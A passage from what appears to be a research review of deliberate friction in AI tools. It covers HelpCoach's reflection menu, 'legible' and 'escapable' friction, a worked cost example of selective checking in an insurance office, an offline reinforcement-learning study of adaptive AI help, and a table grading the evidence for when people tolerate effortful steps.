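The menu appeared for 40% of questions, only slightly less often than on every second message. If students disliked it less than the earlier version, the lower frequency can't be the main reason. It may have helped that students could see why the menu appeared and could dismiss it. They skipped it on 8% of their questions, or about one in five of the times it appeared, so they usually completed the step. But Jin and colleagues also redesigned the menu and improved the chatbot between the studies, and did not compare the two versions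 directly.

HelpCoach users also seemed to remember more. The two groups' gains did not differ significantly right after the tasks, but a week later HelpCoach users scored 1.9 points higher on a six-question test than they had before the tasks, compared with 0.3 points higher in the other group. The evidence is promising but fragile, because only 17 of the 20 HelpCoach users and 13 of the other 20 students came back.

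HelpCoach sometimes interrupted people who needed no help. Its judgments matched those of human raters about 83% of the time on each of the two things it checked. It also treated questions containing "it" or "that" as vague, even when the previous message made the meaning clear. One student thought the system "rather useless" for people who already know the field. A less sensitive system would interrupt less but might also prompt less reflection.

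### A stated purpose and a way out

HelpCoach told students why it was interrupting them and let them refuse. *Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026) recommends both features after a study in which six designers used an AI tool for product ideas. The tool first worked normally, then hid every second word of its suggestions, then showed them one word at a time, and finally replaced them with cryptic metaphors.

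Four of the designers mostly made use of these obstacles. They picked out keywords from the broken text or thought of their own ideas during the delay, and one called the metaphors liberating. The other two mostly found the obstacles a hindrance, and one called the altered versions "just annoying."

Kocaballi and colleagues recommend that friction be "legible", meaning that the tool explains its purpose. A message could read, "This tool shows fragments to help you build ideas, not copy them." Without this explanation, a user may reasonably think the software is broken. They also recommend making friction "escapable", because people may abandon a tool if they can't escape the friction.

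The two recommendations can conflict. An explanation might persuade people to stay with a step, but an easy exit lets them leave before it has had any effect. The researchers note this conflict but leave it for later work. They tested neither recommendation, since none of the designers compared explained with unexplained friction or had a button to turn it off. Everyone also met the obstacles in the same order, so the designer who gave up on the metaphors may have been tired.

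An exit can also be a switch between modes. *SwitchTube*, a 2023 paper by Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, describes an app with one mode for exploring and another that helps users stick to what they came for. Users switch modes by hand, which is a small burden. *SwitchTube* considers having the software choose instead, but warns that wrong guesses could provoke reactance. It suggests starting from a strong signal of intent, such as a search query. An AI tool could similarly offer guiding questions when someone asks for help choosing a topic, and direct answers when they ask it to correct their grammar.

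### Selective friction

A step that interrupts people only when it is likely to change the outcome would waste less of their time. Under the earlier inequality, the designer should add the step to a particular case when

p × q × S > c

where p is now the AI's estimated chance of error in that case, not its average error rate, and the other terms mean the same as before.

Suppose an insurance office handles 1,000 claims and the AI gets 50 of them wrong. The step takes two minutes and catches 60% of the errors it covers, and an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes. Assume staff check answers only when prompted and never change a correct answer to a wrong one.

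| Where the step appears | Minutes spent | Errors covered | Errors caught | Net minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 claims | 2,000 | 50 | 30 | −200 |
| 100 claims that a good predictor marks as risky | 200 | 40 | 24 | 1,240 |
| 100 claims chosen at random | 200 | 5 | 3 | −20 |

With a good predictor, the office catches 80% as many errors as it would with the universal step, for a tenth of the effort. If the predictor is no better than chance, the step isn't worth having. Even with a good predictor, the selective version misses six errors that the universal one would catch. Catching them would take 1,800 more minutes, or five hours per error. The universal step is therefore better when an uncaught error is worse than losing five hours, as it may be in a hospital.

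In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained software to choose when to give which kind of help. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions tend to bring the highest reward. "Offline" means that it learns from existing records instead of experimenting on new users. The task was to pick the better of two sets of exercises for an invented person, such as a cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible.

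Before each question, the system observed five things:

- whether the person was high or low in need for cognition
- which of four considerations decided the question, such as safety or the person's goal
- whether the AI's advice was right
- how well the person had done on earlier questions of that type
- how well the person had done on three questions at the start

These make 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible situations. In each, the system chose between giving no help, showing the AI's recommendation with an explanation, showing both only on request, or showing the explanation alone, a relative of the partial explanations in de Jong's experiments. Its reward was

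r = (1 − λ) × p + λ × d

Here, p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise, and d is the same for a later question on the same topic, answered without AI. When the weight λ is 0, the system optimizes only for the current answer, and when λ is 1, it optimizes only for learning.

The researchers collected 24 decisions from each of 142 people, who received different kinds of help more or less at random. When only the current answer counts, the method roughly amounts to finding which kind of help went with the most correct answers in each situation. With 64 situations and four kinds of help, each combination has an average of only about 13 decisions.

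Even so, the results held up with new participants. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those who received help that the system had optimized for accuracy made significantly more correct choices than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. This was true of both high and low scorers on need for cognition. In the first experiment, high scorers with optimized help were correct 75% of the time, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone.

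These gains depend on the system having information about whether the AI was right, which a real system would lack. It learned to withhold advice mainly when the advice was wrong. With only two options, a system with this information could recommend the other one and would not need a person. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge the simplification, which they made to keep the experiment clean. A real system would have to estimate the chance of error, and the gains would shrink as the estimates got worse.

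Optimizing for learning worked less well. In the first experiment, low scorers learned more with help optimized for learning than with help optimized for accuracy, but the larger experiment did not repeat this result. The two aims can also conflict. In the larger experiment, low scorers who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, but they also overrelied more, perhaps because they read the misleading explanations and found them plausible.

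Adapting the help did not make the task noticeably less pleasant. In the larger experiment, enjoyment, mental demand and trust did not differ significantly between the six ways of providing help, and people who learned more did not enjoy the task less. This counts against a fixed trade-off between how much a design makes people think and how much they like it. But the system mostly varied what the AI showed and never made anyone write a reason or wait, so the study did not test whether people would accept those steps if they were required only at the right moments.

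*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people relied more on AI help when they saw it less often. This effect disappeared under time pressure, when they were overrelying more anyway. Selective friction could also increase reliance if users start to assume the system has already checked any case without an extra step. In the insurance example, ten of the 900 unmarked claims are still wrong.

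Unpredictable timing can itself annoy people. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), participants came to expect help at certain moments and were frustrated when it came at others, even if the help was just as good. A selective tool may need to show why it has stopped the user, for example by pointing to the uncertain figure.

### Grading the conditions for tolerable effort

These studies suggest seven conditions under which people may tolerate effort, though none of the seven has strong support. In the table, "moderate" means that at least one controlled comparison, or a large set of records, supports part of the claim. "Weak" means that the support comes mainly from users' comments, small studies or indirect comparisons.

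| Condition | Support | Evidence over weeks or longer |
|---|---|---|
| The step comes early in the task | moderate | none |
| The step responds to the user's progress | weak | none |
| The step is infrequent | moderate | hospital records, but no experiment |
| The tool states the step's purpose | weak | one semester, without a comparison group |
| The user can see the benefit | moderate | usage records, but no experiment |
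| The user can skip the step | moderate | usage records, but no experiment |
| The step fits the user | weak | none |

The main evidence for placing effort early comes from Engage-to-Unlock, in which people worked harder at the start without reporting significantly more frustration. In the programming course with AI hints, students were also more likely to answer a reflection prompt when it came before the hint. But neither study shows that people prefer an early step to a late one. In *Stop Writing for Me*, early questions quickly reduced the burden, while later ones drew people further into the story, so the best timing may depend on the step's purpose.

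The evidence that responding to users' progress makes effort more tolerable is weaker than the idea's appeal suggests. The only comparison with a timer was flawed, and it found no advantage in how people felt. HelpCoach was received more favorably, but its skip button or better menu could explain that.

Most of the evidence for using these steps sparingly comes from cases where people saw them often. Doctors who got many kidney alerts overrode more of them, and testers of a coding tool refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. de Jong expects the same of reflective prompts, because people learn to answer a familiar prompt without thinking. None of this evidence comes from experiments that randomly varied how often a step appeared. People might also never learn to use a step well if they rarely see it.

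Telling users the purpose of an effortful step is easy, but its effect has hardly been tested. Most of the physics students who heard a talk about the learning illusion said the talk helped, but there was no comparison group. A false or exaggerated purpose could backfire once users notice that the step never catches errors.

There is better evidence that people tolerate effort when they can see its benefit. Users of a coding agent reject plans far more often than single actions, and maze solvers checked more carefully when a right answer paid more. But a perceived benefit is not always real. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, the exercise that people found most helpful did not reliably reduce overreliance. Conversely, the Connect Four players disliked a pop-up that was helping them.

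An exit seems to make a tool more acceptable. In the forecasting experiments, far more people chose a model when they could adjust its forecasts. But an exit doesn't ensure that people keep doing the work. HelpCoach's students mostly did during one session, while many coding-tool users have turned off their permission prompts. In medicine, an exit can be necessary for safety, as the warfarin trial showed.

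Fitting a design to its user could plausibly make effort more tolerable, because the same step clearly helped some people and obstructed others. It is harder to show that a system can tell these people apart. Buçinca and colleagues found that when people had to request the AI's advice, low scorers on need for cognition opened it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for high scorers, so low scorers usually worked without it. But the experiments never gave either group the help optimized for the other, so they don't show that matching help to this trait improved anything. Fitting the design to the stage of work may be simpler and more practical, because users can tell a tool whether they are exploring or editing, and it doesn't need to assess their personality.

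Experiments lasting weeks are feasible. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people assigned to the challenging chatbot finished all their sessions, though the study varied only the chatbot's attitude and added no required step. A similar study could randomly assign new users of an AI tool to complete a demanding step on either every case or one case in ten, and give half of each group a skip button. Planted errors would show who was still thinking in the final week. The researchers could then make the step optional for everyone and see how many left it on.
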